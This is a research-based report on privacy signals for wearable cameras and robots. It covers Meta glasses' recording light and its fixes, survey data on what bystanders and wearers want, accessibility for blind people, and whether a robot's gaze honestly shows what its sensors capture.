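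Meta responded in July 2026 with an update that shuts off the camera if the glasses detect that someone has damaged the light. Quiroz-Gutierrez says the update is for the second generation. Meta makes the same promise for its AI glasses on its privacy page but doesn't name a generation, so it is unclear whether Gen 1 owners have the protection. Many of the glasses in use could be Gen 1, which went on sale in 2023.

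In the same blog post, Meta announced that it was removing Marketplace listings that offer to disable the light, and that it might sue people who offer the service or ban their accounts. Removing the listings makes the service harder to find on Marketplace, but it doesn't affect glasses that people have already altered, and sellers can advertise elsewhere. The threat of legal action may deter some of them.

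Meta also defended using a light instead of a sound, arguing that a shutter noise loud enough for people nearby to hear would be impractical on glasses. The *Aware* experiment gives this some support, since most participants missed the shutter sound. But a sound can reach someone facing the other way, and sunshine doesn't weaken it, so Meta's argument is a better reason not to rely on sound alone than to leave it out.

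On 27 August Alex Himel, who runs Meta's wearables business, announced a fix for wearers covering the recording light after they start recording. It was the company's second privacy update for the glasses in less than two months (Bell, 2026, *Meta is closing a loophole that allowed people to record*). The announcement, as Android Authority reports it, does not distinguish between the two generations of the glasses. Himel expects further updates to be necessary.

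This fix seems to work. According to TechRadar's *Testing confirms Meta Glasses' new firmware fixes the 'covering the light' exploit*, an independent test in September found that the glasses can no longer record if the light is covered at any time. The Hamburg report came out two weeks after Meta began sending out the fix, so the timing gap it describes applies to older software. Its other finding may still hold, because checking throughout a recording doesn't help if the sensor fails to detect that the light is covered. The September test was about covered lights, so it doesn't show how well the July update recognizes damaged ones.

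Even perfect checks would only guarantee that the light was uncovered and lit. Tom would still have to be close enough to see it, and a Gen 2 wearer could still ask the AI about him while the light was off.

### Blurred faces in AI questions

Meta says it protects bystanders differently when a wearer asks the AI a question, by having the assistant automatically blur faces and licence plates in the frame. Google, which has worked with Samsung on camera glasses, also redacts faces in AI queries.

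Unlike a light, redaction protects people who are asleep, facing away or unaware that smart glasses exist, without any action on their part. It also limits what a wearer can find out, because an assistant that receives a blurred face can't easily identify the person. If a wearer asks about a menu and a stranger is in the background, blurring the stranger's face probably helps them more than a light they would have missed.

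But blurring a face doesn't disguise a voice, and it doesn't hide distinctive clothing or a visible name badge, both of which Hamburg's commissioner says can identify a person. How much it protects people also depends on where it happens. If the glasses or the phone blur the face, the company never receives it, but if a server does the blurring, the original image has already left the wearer's devices. Hamburg's investigators found that the software masked faces with a circle before it stored some images locally, but encryption prevented them from following most of the rest of the images' route.

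Bystanders can't tell whether a pair of glasses blurs their faces. They would have to know the brand, the mode and the company's current policy even to guess. Redaction therefore can't replace the light for someone who wants to object or walk away. It works better alongside a light that also comes on when the wearer asks the AI a question. It would be more useful to ask Google, Samsung and any other rival to Meta for such a light than for redaction alone.

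### Face recognition and glasses that never stop sensing

In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the magazine *WIRED* reported that software for Meta's glasses contained face recognition. According to PPC Land, someone could trigger it manually to identify people the glasses had encountered before. Meta changed the software in late June so that this no longer worked.

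Hamburg's investigators found traces of something similar. The app's database had tables with names such as "face_group" and "face_to_face_group", but they were empty, and tests found no sign that the glasses were identifying anyone. PPC Land suggests that the investigators probably tested a different version of the software. Even if they didn't, the findings are compatible, because a feature that nobody has switched on would leave its tables empty. Either way, the evidence shows that Meta had built much of what it would need to recognize faces, but not that it was doing so for ordinary customers.

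Face recognition would make the light much less informative, even if the light worked perfectly. The light flashes the same way whether a photo goes into an album or software matches it against every face the wearer has met, though the difference matters a great deal to the person in the picture. The matching can also happen hours later, when the light is off and the person has gone home. Because face recognition is software, a company can add it to glasses people already own, so someone who has learned what the light means could be wrong about it a month later.

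Always-on sensing is a bigger problem for the light. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that Meta was testing "super-sensing" glasses, which Quiroz-Gutierrez describes as collecting sound continuously and taking a photo every few seconds. The wearer could later ask the AI what they had seen or heard. Executives had discussed leaving the light off during this, though the plans could change. Meta does not comment on prototypes, but a spokesperson pointed to its research on glasses that help people without capturing photos and videos the way ordinary cameras do.

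The executives were understandably tempted to leave the light off. If the glasses took a photo every five seconds all day, and each photo set off the one-second flash of the Gen 1 glasses, the light would be on for a fifth of the time. People would soon take the flashing as a sign that someone was wearing that brand of glasses, and would no longer notice when the wearer started to film them in particular. But if the glasses took photos with the light off, people would no longer have reason to think that the camera was idle when the light was dark. Owners of ordinary Meta glasses would also lose this way of reassuring people, because strangers can't be expected to tell the models apart.

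According to the *Financial Times*, Meta would not store the raw footage and sound, and the wearer would have no access to them. That would protect Tom substantially, since the wearer could not post a clip of him online or play his words back to his manager. Under Bitkom's distinction, this might not count as recording. But the glasses could answer questions about the day only if they kept something from it, such as a transcript or a description of each scene. Ines could ask in the evening what Tom had said about the supplier's prices and get a good answer. The maker could still truthfully tell Tom that the light had stayed off because there was no recording.

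## What wearers and bystanders ask of a recording signal

Most wearers and most bystanders think a small light on the frame is not enough warning. They disagree about what to add and how much say the person being recorded should have.

*Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured this disagreement in mainland China by surveying 293 people as bystanders and 232 as wearers. Everyone first saw photographs of camera glasses with an explanation of the light, then read six short scenes: a travel video in the street, shopping in a mall, a work meeting, a hospital consultation, a party with friends and a gym workout. Bystanders rated how concerned they would be and what they would expect of the wearer. Wearers rated whether recording was reasonable, how concerned they would be about affecting others, and what they would be willing to do. All ratings used seven-point scales.

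Only 23.3% of the "wearers" were current or former users of the glasses. The researchers recruited them from enthusiast groups and brand communities, and recruited the bystanders from university mailing lists, so some of the difference between the groups may reflect who joined each one. More than 80% of the participants had a bachelor's degree, and the answers all come from a single country. They show what people say they would want or do in imagined encounters.

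### How the gap changes with the setting

Wearers rated recording as at least somewhat reasonable in every scene, from 5.92 out of 7 for the street to 4.17 for the gym. Bystanders were more concerned than wearers overall (5.07 versus 4.59), but the difference varied by scene.

| Scene | Bystanders' concern minus wearers' concern |
|---|---|
| Party with friends | 0.79 |
| Mall, among strangers | 0.72 |
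| Street, with travel companions | 0.51 |
| Gym, among strangers | 0.42 |
| Work meeting | No significant difference |
| Hospital, among strangers | No significant difference |

The gym and the hospital caused the most concern, but wearers largely shared that concern. Wearers misjudged other people's feelings more at the party and in the mall.

The researchers also asked about five kinds of information, such as the purpose of the recording, and five protective measures, such as blurring faces. Across all six scenes, the groups differed significantly on only two of these ten items, data sharing and prior consent, and not on advance notice. Wearers seem fairly willing to tell people they are recording but less willing to let them refuse.

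In the gym, wearers and bystanders also disagreed about notice. Bystanders' expectations exceeded wearers' willingness by 1.04 points on data sharing, 0.98 on what the recording contains, 0.81 on consent and 0.71 on notice, even though wearers knew that people there would mind. Wang and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is mainly about control and secondarily about information. The gym figures fit this conclusion less well, because the gap was larger on the recording's content than on consent. A one-point gap also doesn't mean that wearers refused, since the average wearer could be willing, but less than bystanders expected.

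Depending on the scene, 65% to 90% of bystanders said they would do something about the recording. The most common response was to avoid the camera, while 26% to 51% would ask the wearer to stop. In the work meeting, 35% would accept being recorded, compared with 10% to 15% elsewhere. The researchers suspect that workplace relationships discourage people from objecting. If so, Tom's silence in a meeting would be poor evidence that he had agreed to be recorded.

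Bruna, who interviewed users and non-users between March and August 2026, also links the acceptability of filming to the place, particularly places of "implicit consent", and to the wearer's intention, which a recording light cannot show. Some people film to gather evidence, and Bruna describes non-users as caught between resistance to the glasses and regret at not having had a pair themselves. The same person may object to a stranger's recording and wish they had made one during a dispute.

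### A light, a sound or a message

Wearers in the Chinese survey were slightly less satisfied with the light than bystanders were. The table shows how many in each group thought the light was sufficient and which additions they chose from a list. Respondents could choose more than one addition.

| Answer | Bystanders | Wearers |
|---|---|---|
| The light is sufficient | 41.3% | 35.3% |
| Add a sound | 71.7% | 58.6% |
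| Make the visual signal stronger | 60.8% | 47.4% |
| Notify people's smartphones | 41.3% | 24.6% |
| Have the wearer tell people | 34.5% | 59.7% |

The clearest difference is between the last two rows. The wearer decides whether, when and how to mention the camera when giving spoken notice, but not when a phone message is sent automatically. CNIL's first recommendation to wearers is to tell people aloud. This works well between colleagues at a desk, but it depends on the honesty of the person recording, and a wearer can't speak to everyone in a street.

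CNIL's own survey found even broader support for some kind of signal, though the wording of the questions matters a good deal. *Les Français et les lunettes connectées* (Potéreau and Gouttefangeas, 2026) reports the survey of 2,128 adults, a representative sample of the French population, conducted online from 22 to 29 January 2026.

CNIL has publicized the finding that 67% of survey respondents see a privacy risk in smart glasses. Respondents were reacting to a statement that the glasses "represent a problem" of intrusion into people's privacy, with photos taken without consent and surveillance as examples. Earlier in the survey, when people who had heard of the glasses could list anything that came to mind, about 2% mentioned privacy or intrusion. Most respondents therefore recognize the problem when someone describes it, but they may not think of it when a person in thick-framed glasses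 sits down opposite them.

In the same survey, 86% of respondents said they would find it disturbing if someone photographed or filmed them with smart glasses without informing them, and 91% said they would like to be informed when a person "takes a photo or films" with the glasses. Neither question mentioned drawbacks such as noise or frequent phone alerts, which made it easy to agree. The questions also covered only photos and filming, so they don't show whether people want a signal when a wearer asks an AI assistant about the scene. The light on the second-generation Ray-Ban Meta glasses stays off in that case.

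Respondents who wanted to be informed could choose only one method. A light got 29%, a combination of signals 26%, a smartphone notification 23% and a sound 18%. The pollsters' heading presents a combination, or failing that a light, as the preferred answer. CNIL's summary of the survey, *How do the French view smart glasses?* (Biéri, 2026), sees no clear favourite. That is the better reading because the light's three-point lead is close to the margin of error.

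Sound was far more popular in China than in France, but the survey questions differed. In China people could choose a sound along with the light and any other signals, while in France choosing a sound meant giving up the other options. Some of the 26% who wanted a combination may well have wanted a sound included. People seem to like having a sound added to other signals but dislike having it replace them. Neither survey tested whether people would notice the signals they chose, and in the Berkeley laptop experiment fewer than half of participants reported the webcam light even when it was on a list.

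Many people want to own smart glasses and also want to be told when other wearers are recording. In the French survey, 36% said they would like to own smart glasses, and only 9% did not ask to be informed about other people's recordings, so at least 27% of the population must want both.

Researchers were divided over lights well before these surveys. Bipat and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Analyzing the Use of Camera Glasses in the Wild* that the lights on Snap's Spectacles eased tension with bystanders by signaling a recording. Koelle, Wolf and Boll (2018) had already examined in *Beyond LED status lights* what privacy notices on body-worn cameras need besides a status light. Koelle, Wallbaum and colleagues (2019) then tried a small screen as a status indicator in everyday surroundings. They were concerned that people near an always-on camera can't tell whether they are "in the frame", which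 a light doesn't show.

### Twelve mechanisms, rated by experts and wearers

In their second study, Wang and colleagues asked 20 people, working in pairs, to assess twelve ways of protecting bystanders. Each pair had one researcher or designer in human-computer interaction and one person who used camera glasses. Nobody took part as an ordinary bystander, so the ratings show what experts and wearers think would work for other people.

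| Who acts | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| The glasses inform people | Ring of coloured lights; sounds or spoken alerts; outward-facing display; message to nearby phones |
| The bystander expresses a wish | Hand gesture; wearable marker; preference sent out by a phone app; permission request on the bystander's phone |
| The glasses protect people automatically | Face blurring; camera shut-off in sensitive places |
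| Online platforms trace recordings | Watermark identifying the device; alert when a registered person's face appears in an upload |

Automatic shut-off scored highest for protecting privacy, with 6.8 out of 7 from the researchers and 6.0 from the wearers. Face blurring also scored well, although one wearer pointed out that the battery already dies after four ten-minute videos and that blurring would drain it faster.

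Wearers gave the ring of lights 5.7 for effectiveness, while researchers gave it only 3.9. Although most wearers in the survey found the existing light insufficient, wearers may have seen the ring as an improvement because it is larger and uses different colours for filming, AI use and livestreaming. They would also find a light convenient, since it requires no action from them.

Permission requests scored well for privacy, but wearers gave them only 2.6 for ease of use. One wearer imagined negotiating with 100 people at a tourist site and missing the moment. The objection to gestures and markers was that they make the person at risk do the work. Yet bystanders have sometimes welcomed such tools. In *Exploring Design Directions for Wearable Privacy*, Krombholz, Dabrowski and colleagues (2017) showed 20 interviewees three concepts for telling cameras their wishes: a phone app, a bracelet and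 special clothing. Most preferred the bracelet, but all three concepts put the effort on the bystander, so this preference doesn't show that they thought that was fair.

*See Me If You Can* (2026) proposes the opposite default, in which the glasses protect a bystander's privacy unless that person opts in. Tom would not need the bracelet, and the default would also help people who never learn that a camera is there.

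One wearer in the Chinese interviews doubted that notice alone was enough: "What's the point of awareness? I know, but can I stop it?"

### Why wearers resist stronger signals

*In Focus, Out of Privacy* (Bhardwaj, Ponticello and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest account of wearers' views of the light. Six existing users of camera glasses and nine newcomers kept a diary about the glasses for 14 days and then gave interviews. They thought that the indicators were ineffective and that the glasses looked too ordinary for people who didn't know the product to notice the camera. According to the paper's summary, they felt emotionally burdened by having to protect bystanders' privacy themselves.

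The wearers asked for conspicuous signals, so that bystanders would know about a recording, but also for less noticeable ones, to avoid attracting attention. These requests are hard to combine because a light or sound on the frame can't easily reach only the people in the picture. Somebody filming a friend in a café, for example, may want the friend to know without making every other table look round.

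The newcomers examined the glasses more critically than existing users did. Wang and colleagues similarly found that wearers who knew the glasses better worried less about privacy, while bystanders stayed concerned however much they knew. Using the glasses may make people more relaxed about privacy, or relaxed people may be more likely to buy them. Either way, a company that tests a signal mainly on its regular customers will probably underestimate how concerned bystanders are.

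Wearers also have reason to resist a signal when they want to film candidly. If the glasses announced aloud that they were recording, a child at play would stop and look up, and the parent filming would lose the scene. One wearer in the Chinese interviews thought a sudden loud voice during photography would be awkward, and another said an outward-facing display would spoil the look of the glasses so much that they wouldn't buy them.

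Wearers may overestimate how relaxed their friends are about being filmed. A researcher in the interviews said that filming is "no big deal" among friends, but wearers' and bystanders' concern differed most in the party scene. Friends and relatives may keep quiet to avoid spoiling the evening.

Assistive use is the best reason to limit recording signals. Blind people may need a camera to read a sign or find a door, and a signal that sounded each time would draw attention to them all day. In *If sighted people know, I should be able to know*, Zhao, Yao and colleagues (2022) spoke to visually impaired people who already have this problem with phones. Their screen readers, which read the display aloud, reveal to everyone nearby when they start the camera, while sighted people can mute their phones. A signal that meant "assistive use" might reassure bystanders, but it would also disclose the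 wearer's disability to strangers.

### Bystanders who cannot see the light

Zhao and colleagues also studied visually impaired people as bystanders. They surveyed 90 of them, 50 of whom were completely blind, and 96 sighted people, then interviewed 16 of the visually impaired respondents. Across twelve scenes involving phones, smart glasses and security cameras, 70% to 90% of the blind respondents said they could seldom or never tell when a camera was capturing them. Most sighted respondents could tell at least sometimes, except with smart glasses.

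Some people with low vision could make out an indicator light, or recognize a phone camera from the way its owner moved. When camera glasses had no light, they assumed the glasses were ordinary. The blind participants relied on shutter sounds and on what people around them said. They pointed out that owners can mute the shutter sound, that noise drowns it out, and that its source is hard to locate.

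Asking the person with the camera to turn it off helps only partly. Lily, a blind participant, said that after asking, there was "no way for me to verify" that the person had done it. Several other participants had given up trying to protect themselves. The paper's title comes from a participant's argument for being able to know about a camera if sighted people do, and a light cannot meet that standard for someone who cannot see it.

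Nine of the 16 participants wanted a device to alert them to nearby cameras by sound or vibration. They preferred something discreet on a phone or watch they already carried, at little or no cost. They also wanted to know whether they were in the picture, which they could not learn from a general alert about a nearby camera. Seven expected people to ask for consent before filming.

A phone message comes closest to meeting these wishes, but fewer wearers in the Chinese survey chose it than any other addition. Among the four mechanisms in which the glasses inform people, the interviewed experts and wearers rated it highest for privacy, at 5.05 out of 7, and lowest for social acceptability, at 3.45. One participant expected phone makers to block it. The message would also reach people behind the wearer, whom the camera can't see. Even so, blind bystanders probably can't get equal notice without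 a sound or a message to something they carry.

In the survey, visually impaired respondents were more comfortable than sighted ones around smart glasses. In the interviews, many associated the glasses with assistive technology, and 12 of the 16 were more tolerant of a camera if its user had a disability. Their tolerance had limits, though, and a stranger wearing camera glasses in a public toilet was the least comfortable of the twelve scenes, averaging 2.09 out of 5.

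### Signals that change with the place

Wang and colleagues propose that glasses adapt to their surroundings, because their interviewees chose different mechanisms for different places. For public spaces, eight in ten researchers and eight in ten wearers chose the ring of lights, and no wearer chose gestures. For gyms and changing rooms, 60% to 70% chose automatic shut-off.

In an example set in a park, the ring shows what the camera is doing, and the glasses start blurring faces as the crowd grows. In another, set in an office, colleagues set their preferences in advance, such as "photo only", and their phones send them to the glasses. The wearer can then photograph the whiteboard without discussion, but trying to film the group triggers an audible request for consent. In a third, set in a gym, the glasses blur people who wear an opt-out marker, and the camera shuts off when the wearer enters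 the changing room.

The office design might suit Tom, who could state a preference once instead of confronting Ines each time. It would help less with a visitor who had set no preference, or an employee who worried what a manager would think if they chose "do not film me". A signal that varies from place to place is also harder to learn. Someone used to hearing an alert in the office could assume that silence in the street means nobody is filming.

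The researchers have not built the system, and their graphs of how it would improve transparency and protection are illustrations, not measurements. The glasses would need to detect their location and how crowded it is, so protecting people would require more sensing. Participants noted that satellite positioning can't distinguish between floors of a building, which matters if a changing room is below a café.

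Automatic shut-off also conflicts with assistive use in the places where bystanders most want it. Noah, one of the blind people Zhao and colleagues interviewed, decided against having a remote helper look through the glasses in a public toilet, out of respect for the other people there. But if a computer program could recognize the stalls and the sink, Noah "might demand my right" to wear them. Henry, who is also blind, thought a cane was enough. A maker could let the software find the sink without storing or sending any images, but the other people in the room would have no way to know that.

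## What people infer from a robot's gaze

Camera glasses point roughly where their wearer is looking, so people nearby can guess what the camera sees. A robot's cameras can be anywhere on its body, but many designers still give robots a face with moving eyes. The eyes provide a gaze cue, which is a real or simulated eye or head movement that people use to infer where attention is directed.

Eyes are a tempting signal because people can read them without instruction, unlike a recording light. When one person glances to the side, others tend to look the same way. *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust* (Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, 2026) reports that this reflex appears early in childhood.

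Human gaze is fairly reliable evidence of what a person sees. Krüger, Oshima and Fang (2024), in *Virtual Reflections on a Dynamic 2D Eye Model Improve Spatial Reference Identification*, point out that human eyes both take in light and show other people where someone is looking. But a robot's eyes may be a drawing on a screen, with its camera somewhere else.

Even crude eyes can direct people's attention. Onnasch, Schweidler and Schmidt (2023), in *The potential of robot eyes as predictive cues in HRI*, showed 39 people a pair of arrows, human eyes and two designs of robot eyes, and all four were easy to read and had this effect. Eyes may also suggest that a robot has a mind. PsyPost's *the presence of eyes affects perception of mind in robots* describes two online experiments on whether adding eyes makes people more inclined to think so. Young children may be harder to persuade of this,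 since Manzi et al. (2026), in *Preschoolers attribute preferences in response to human but not robot gaze*, found that preschoolers infer what a person likes from where that person looks, but don't do the same with a robot.

### How gaze gives people a role

A robot can use gaze alone to tell people whether they are part of a conversation. *Footing In Human-Robot Conversations* (Mutlu, Shiwa and colleagues, 2009) tested this with Robovie, a humanlike robot that played a travel agent. In pairs, 72 male students from the Osaka area met the robot.

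The researchers first watched how people do it. They hired groups of three men and measured where the speaker looked. When one listener was taking part and the other was only present, the speaker looked at the first 76% of the time, at the second 8% and at the surroundings for the rest. Robovie's gaze copied these proportions. It gave each student one of three roles:

| Role | What Robovie's gaze did |
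|---|---|
| Addressee | Greeted the student, stayed on him for most of the conversation and returned to him when it was his turn to speak |
| Bystander | Greeted the student, then gave him only short glances and never a turn |
| Overhearer | Ignored the student throughout |

A "bystander" here must be someone the robot acknowledges, so the term is narrower than elsewhere. One student in each pair was always an addressee, and the other had one of the three roles.

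Robovie used its gaze to offer the students a turn 311 times, and they took 302 of those turns (97%). In six of the other nine cases, an addressee passed the turn to the student the robot was ignoring, sometimes because he felt awkward about it. Students in the overhearer role felt more ignored and liked the robot less than the others did. Being left out had no clear effect on how much they remembered of what the robot said.

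The conversation was scripted and Robovie did most of the talking, so the 97% might not hold in a livelier discussion. Robovie also had only two people to choose between. Within those limits, the experiment is strong evidence that people accept a role from a robot's gaze without anyone explaining the system to them.

The Robovie study is also an early example of robot gaze that had little to do with sensing. Robovie did not use speech recognition, and an experimenter in the room started each of its turns, choosing from a prepared set of lines. The students it looked at behaved as if it was listening, but the researchers' cameras also recorded the students it ignored.

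### How accurately people read the target

People can tell roughly where a robot is looking, but often not exactly. In *Examining the legibility of humanoid robot arm movements in a pointing task*, Lúčny, Antonj and colleagues (2025) asked 28 people to guess which point on a touchscreen a humanoid robot was aiming for. The robot turned its head towards the point, moved its arm towards it, or did both. The arm stopped 60% or 80% of the way there, and participants touched the screen after a beep.

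People guessed the robot's target more accurately from its head alone than from the first 60% of its arm movement, but less accurately than from the first 80%. They were most accurate when they saw both the head and the arm. Their guesses missed by an average of 12.1 centimetres when the arm stopped at 60% and 8.5 centimetres when it stopped at 80%, so the average error from the head alone was probably about ten centimetres. On a desk, an error of that size could lead someone to think the robot is looking at a phone when it is looking at the contract next to it.

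People answered fastest when the head was their only cue. They did those trials first, when they had the least practice, which makes the result more convincing. But the researchers timed the answers from the beep, so they measured how quickly people decided, not how early in the movement they could have known the answer.

Errors matter more when the target is a person. Krüger, Oshima and Fang, of Honda's research institutes, had 30 people play a word game in groups of three. The players stood two metres from a large screen and one metre apart. A pair of eyes on the screen looked at one player, who had to press a button within three seconds and then say the next word. In some rounds the eyes looked at a gap between players, and nobody was supposed to press.

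Players judged correctly only 82% of the time whether ordinary drawn eyes were looking at them, even though they had practised and were watching for the cue. When the researchers added a small mirror image of the chosen player's face to each pupil, accuracy rose to 94%. Accuracy was 91% with the image alone, without a pupil, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the image rather than the gaze. Players who saw their own face knew they had been chosen without having to work out the angle of the gaze.

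One of the 30 disliked this because seeing their own reflection gave them a strong and uncomfortable sense that something was observing them. A camera above the screen was in fact filming all three players the whole time, no matter which player the eyes were pointed at.

The Honda team later put the reflecting eyes on a robot with two arms and a moving head. In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) had 33 people tell the robot to put a can or a bottle on one of two plates, and say "stop" if it made a mistake. The researchers did not explain the eyes, and they programmed the robot to choose the wrong object in a third of the trials and the wrong plate in another third. People stopped the robot after 9.5 seconds on average when its eyes showed reflections, and after 10.3 seconds when its eyes were plain.

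The gain could have been much larger, because the robot looked at the wrong plate well before it moved its arm there. A few participants stopped it about ten seconds earlier than people did with plain eyes. Most of the others appeared to notice the look but waited for the arm to confirm it. The researchers suggest that people could see what the robot was looking at but not why, since it might have been preparing to act or just checking the table. Similarly, someone whom a robot looks at in a corridor can't tell from its gaze whether it is trying not to run into them or matching their face to a list.

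### When the eyes point the wrong way

Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, at the Technical University of Berlin, tested what happens when a robot's eyes mislead people. They used Sawyer, an industrial robot arm with a screen that showed eyes, arrows or nothing. The arm moved to one of six coloured squares, and participants had to predict which one as quickly as possible. The eyes or arrows pointed to the correct square in all but two trials, which came in the middle of the experiment.

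In the first experiment in *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* (Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, 2025), nobody told the 42 participants what the robot's eyes or arrows meant. The eyes still drew people's attention to the right square sooner than a blank screen did, but didn't make their predictions significantly faster. Only 9 of the 28 people who saw eyes or arrows noticed when these pointed the wrong way. Trust in the robot rose during the part of the experiment that contained these errors.

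For the 2026 paper, the researchers ran an improved version twice, with 42 new people each time. They explained the cues in advance and made the directions easier to tell apart. The eyes now clearly helped. In the first of the two studies, people who saw eyes took 2.5 seconds to look at the correct square and 3.7 seconds to choose it, compared with 3.3 and 4.4 seconds for people without cues. Results for arrows fell in between. Most people also noticed the errors this time, including 13 of the 14 who saw eyes in the first study. The table shows average trust on a five-point scale before and after the block of trials with the two wrong cues.

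| What the screen showed | First study: before | First study: after | Second study: before | Second study: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 3.75 | 2.36 | 3.82 | 2.54 |
| Arrows | 4.14 | 3.18 | 3.96 | 3.14 |
| Nothing | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.64 | 3.79 |

Two misleading looks out of 26 cut trust by well over a point. For the rest of that block, people guided by the robot's eyes were no longer significantly faster than people without that guidance. Trust then recovered quickly. In the first study, it was back to 3.39 after 12 more correct trials, not significantly below its earlier level. Each group had only 14 people, but the drop in trust appeared in both studies.

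These results are more encouraging for factories than for public places. Factory workers get instructions, and the arm shows them within seconds if a cue was wrong. Passers-by are more like the participants in the 2025 experiment, most of whom missed the errors because nobody had told them what to look for. If a robot looks away from someone while its camera is still filming them, nothing happens afterwards to reveal the mistake, so people could go on trusting a cue that is wrong every time.

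### Vehicles that look at pedestrians

Pedestrians often check whether a driver has seen them before they step into the road, which they cannot do when a vehicle has no driver. To address this, Jaguar Land Rover tested driverless pods in 2018 with large eyes that turned towards a pedestrian to show that the pod had detected them.

Chang and colleagues at the University of Tokyo tested a similar idea in *Can Eyes on a Car Reduce Traffic Accidents?*, published in 2022. They put two big motorized eyes on a golf cart, filmed it approaching and showed the scene in virtual reality to nine men and nine women. Participants had three seconds to decide whether to cross. The eyes pointed at them if the cart was going to stop and elsewhere if it wasn't. Without the eyes, men often chose to cross in front of a cart that wasn't stopping, while women often waited for one that was. The eyes reduced both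 kinds of mistake. The sample is too small to support a general claim about men and women, and nobody was in real danger, but the eyes seem to have helped people decide quickly whether to cross.

The cart's eyes were always accurate. *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, a small virtual-reality study by Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz from 2019, tested how people respond to wrong signals, using a display on the outside of a car instead of eyes. People trusted the display highly from the start. Their trust and sense of safety dropped sharply when it was wrong, but both soon recovered. The Berlin experiments show much the same pattern. On a road, however, a person who trusts a wrong signal may be hit before they can learn to be more careful.

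"I have seen you" is also less useful than it sounds, because pedestrians want to know whether the car will stop, and a car can detect someone without giving way. In the Tokyo study, detection and giving way always went together, so participants never had to tell them apart. When several people are waiting, they may also misjudge which of them the car is looking at. In the Honda word game, players standing a metre apart misjudged the gaze of plain eyes almost one time in five. At a crossing, the same mistake could lead someone to step out because the car had "looked" at the person next to them. A signal to everyone that the car is stopping avoids this problem.

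### Eyes that do not do the seeing

In most of these experiments, the robot's gaze was useful because it matched what the robot was about to do. It was a much poorer guide to what the equipment around the robot was sensing.

| Robot | What the gaze suggested | What was going on |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes on a screen in the Honda word game | The machine was watching one player | A camera above the screen filmed all three |
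| Honda's robot with arms | The robot was watching one person or object | A camera above the robot covered the whole table and the people around it, and a set of microphones picked up speech and its direction |
| Robovie | The robot was listening to one student and ignoring the other | The robot recognized no speech, and the researchers recorded both students |

Honda's robot can also show closed eyes, one of several expressions on its screen, but its camera is a separate device that can work while they are closed. The robot's microphones have no visible direction, so people can't tell from where it looks whether it can hear them. They also can't tell from its gaze that it sends their speech to a Google cloud service, which turns it into text.

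This gap between eyes and sensors underlies the charge of dishonest anthropomorphism, which means giving a machine human-like features that mislead people about what it senses. The charge builds on *Averting Robot Eyes*, a 2017 article about robots in the home by Kaminski, a law professor, and three roboticists. People protect their privacy partly by noticing when others are watching. They lower their voices, turn a page over or wait until someone has looked away. A robot with a face encourages them to rely on the same habits, which fail if the robot can see without its eyes. The article therefore proposes "honest anthropomorphism" as one of five design principles, alongside more familiar ones such as collecting as little data as possible.

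Leong and Selinger developed the idea in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* in 2019, classifying the ways human-like design can deceive people and the harm each can do. The clearest case is a robot that closes its eyes while still recording. A robot that looks at one person while filming the whole room is harder to judge. Its gaze is accurate about the person it is looking at, but everyone else wrongly believes they are not being recorded. The designer may never have thought about them, but the designer's intent makes little difference to someone who has just said something private behind the robot's back.

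Designers can reasonably reply that gaze helps people work with robots, and that using it for this purpose makes no promise about privacy. The Berlin participants found the target almost a second sooner when the robot had eyes, and the Honda participants caught mistakes earlier. Removing the eyes from an industrial arm would give up those benefits to prevent a misunderstanding that trained workers may not have. On this view, gaze is acceptable as long as nobody presents it as a sign of what the robot records.

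People draw conclusions about privacy from a robot's gaze whether or not anyone encourages them to. *For You, Not for Everyone* (Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, 2026) cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which people worried less about a robot observing them once it had turned its back. That reaction is sensible if the robot's only camera is at the front, but mistaken if it has another at the back or if the worry is about being overheard.

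An experiment by Nilgar and colleagues shows how much people read into a robot's head movements. A small robot gave each of forty adults a short Japanese lesson, and partway through, another person came in and sat nearby. For half of the participants, the robot then turned its head from side to side to look for the other person, turned its body and screen away from the newcomer, and showed its criticism of the participant silently. For the other half, it faced forward and said the criticism aloud.

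All 20 people in the first group saw the robot look around. Twelve believed it had noticed the newcomer, six were unsure and two thought it hadn't. One wrote that it "turns its face for no reason". In the second group, six people reported that the robot had looked around, although it had not scanned the room. The researchers kept no record of what the software detected in each session, so we can't check who was right. They also asked only the learners, because the newcomer was working for the researchers. A real bystander, who wouldn't know what the robot was for, might have been even less sure.

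This robot comes closer to honest anthropomorphism than Honda's because its camera sits just above its eyes and turns with its head, so it really was looking when it appeared to look around. It had to examine the newcomer to protect the learner's privacy, and it had recorded samples of each learner's face and posture beforehand so that it could tell the two apart. The software analysed the images on the computer running the robot and deleted the learner's profile after the lesson. The newcomer could not have learned how the images were analysed, or that the profile would be deleted, from the robot's head or eyes.

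Designers could use arrows instead of eyes to help people coordinate with a robot while creating fewer false beliefs. An arrow on a robot arm shows where the arm is going without suggesting that anything is watching or has stopped watching. In the Berlin studies, though, arrows sped people up less than eyes did. Eyes are probably worth having on a factory floor, where the people nearby have had instructions, but arrows look like the better choice in a shop or a hospital corridor, where most people have had none.

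### Painted eyes and no camera

A robot can make people feel watched even when it cannot see them. *Perception Is All You Need* (Kadem, 2026) proposes a cardboard robot as a companion for children. The printed card costs less than a Canadian dollar. The robot has no camera, microphone, motor or power supply, but its eyes seem to follow anyone who walks past.

The effect comes from the hollow-face illusion. Each eye is a shallow cone that points into the head, with the pupil painted at the bottom. Someone who walks to the left past an ordinary face sees more of its left side, but with a hollow shape they see more of the right side. The brain assumes that faces bulge outwards, and a bulging face could show more of its right side only if it were turning to follow the viewer, so the viewer sees it turn.

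The illusion weakens within about half a metre, where people can judge depth well with two eyes, and it depends on the face being upright. Babies under eight months don't see it. Kadem also cites a study in which people with schizophrenia mistook hollow faces for normal ones about 6% of the time, compared with 99% for healthy people.

Nobody has yet tested whether the cardboard robot works on children. The paper sets out a theory, a design and a plan for a study with children aged 3 to 11. In the closest earlier study, adults rated a robot with mechanically switchable eyes as more attentive and warmer when its gaze seemed to meet theirs.

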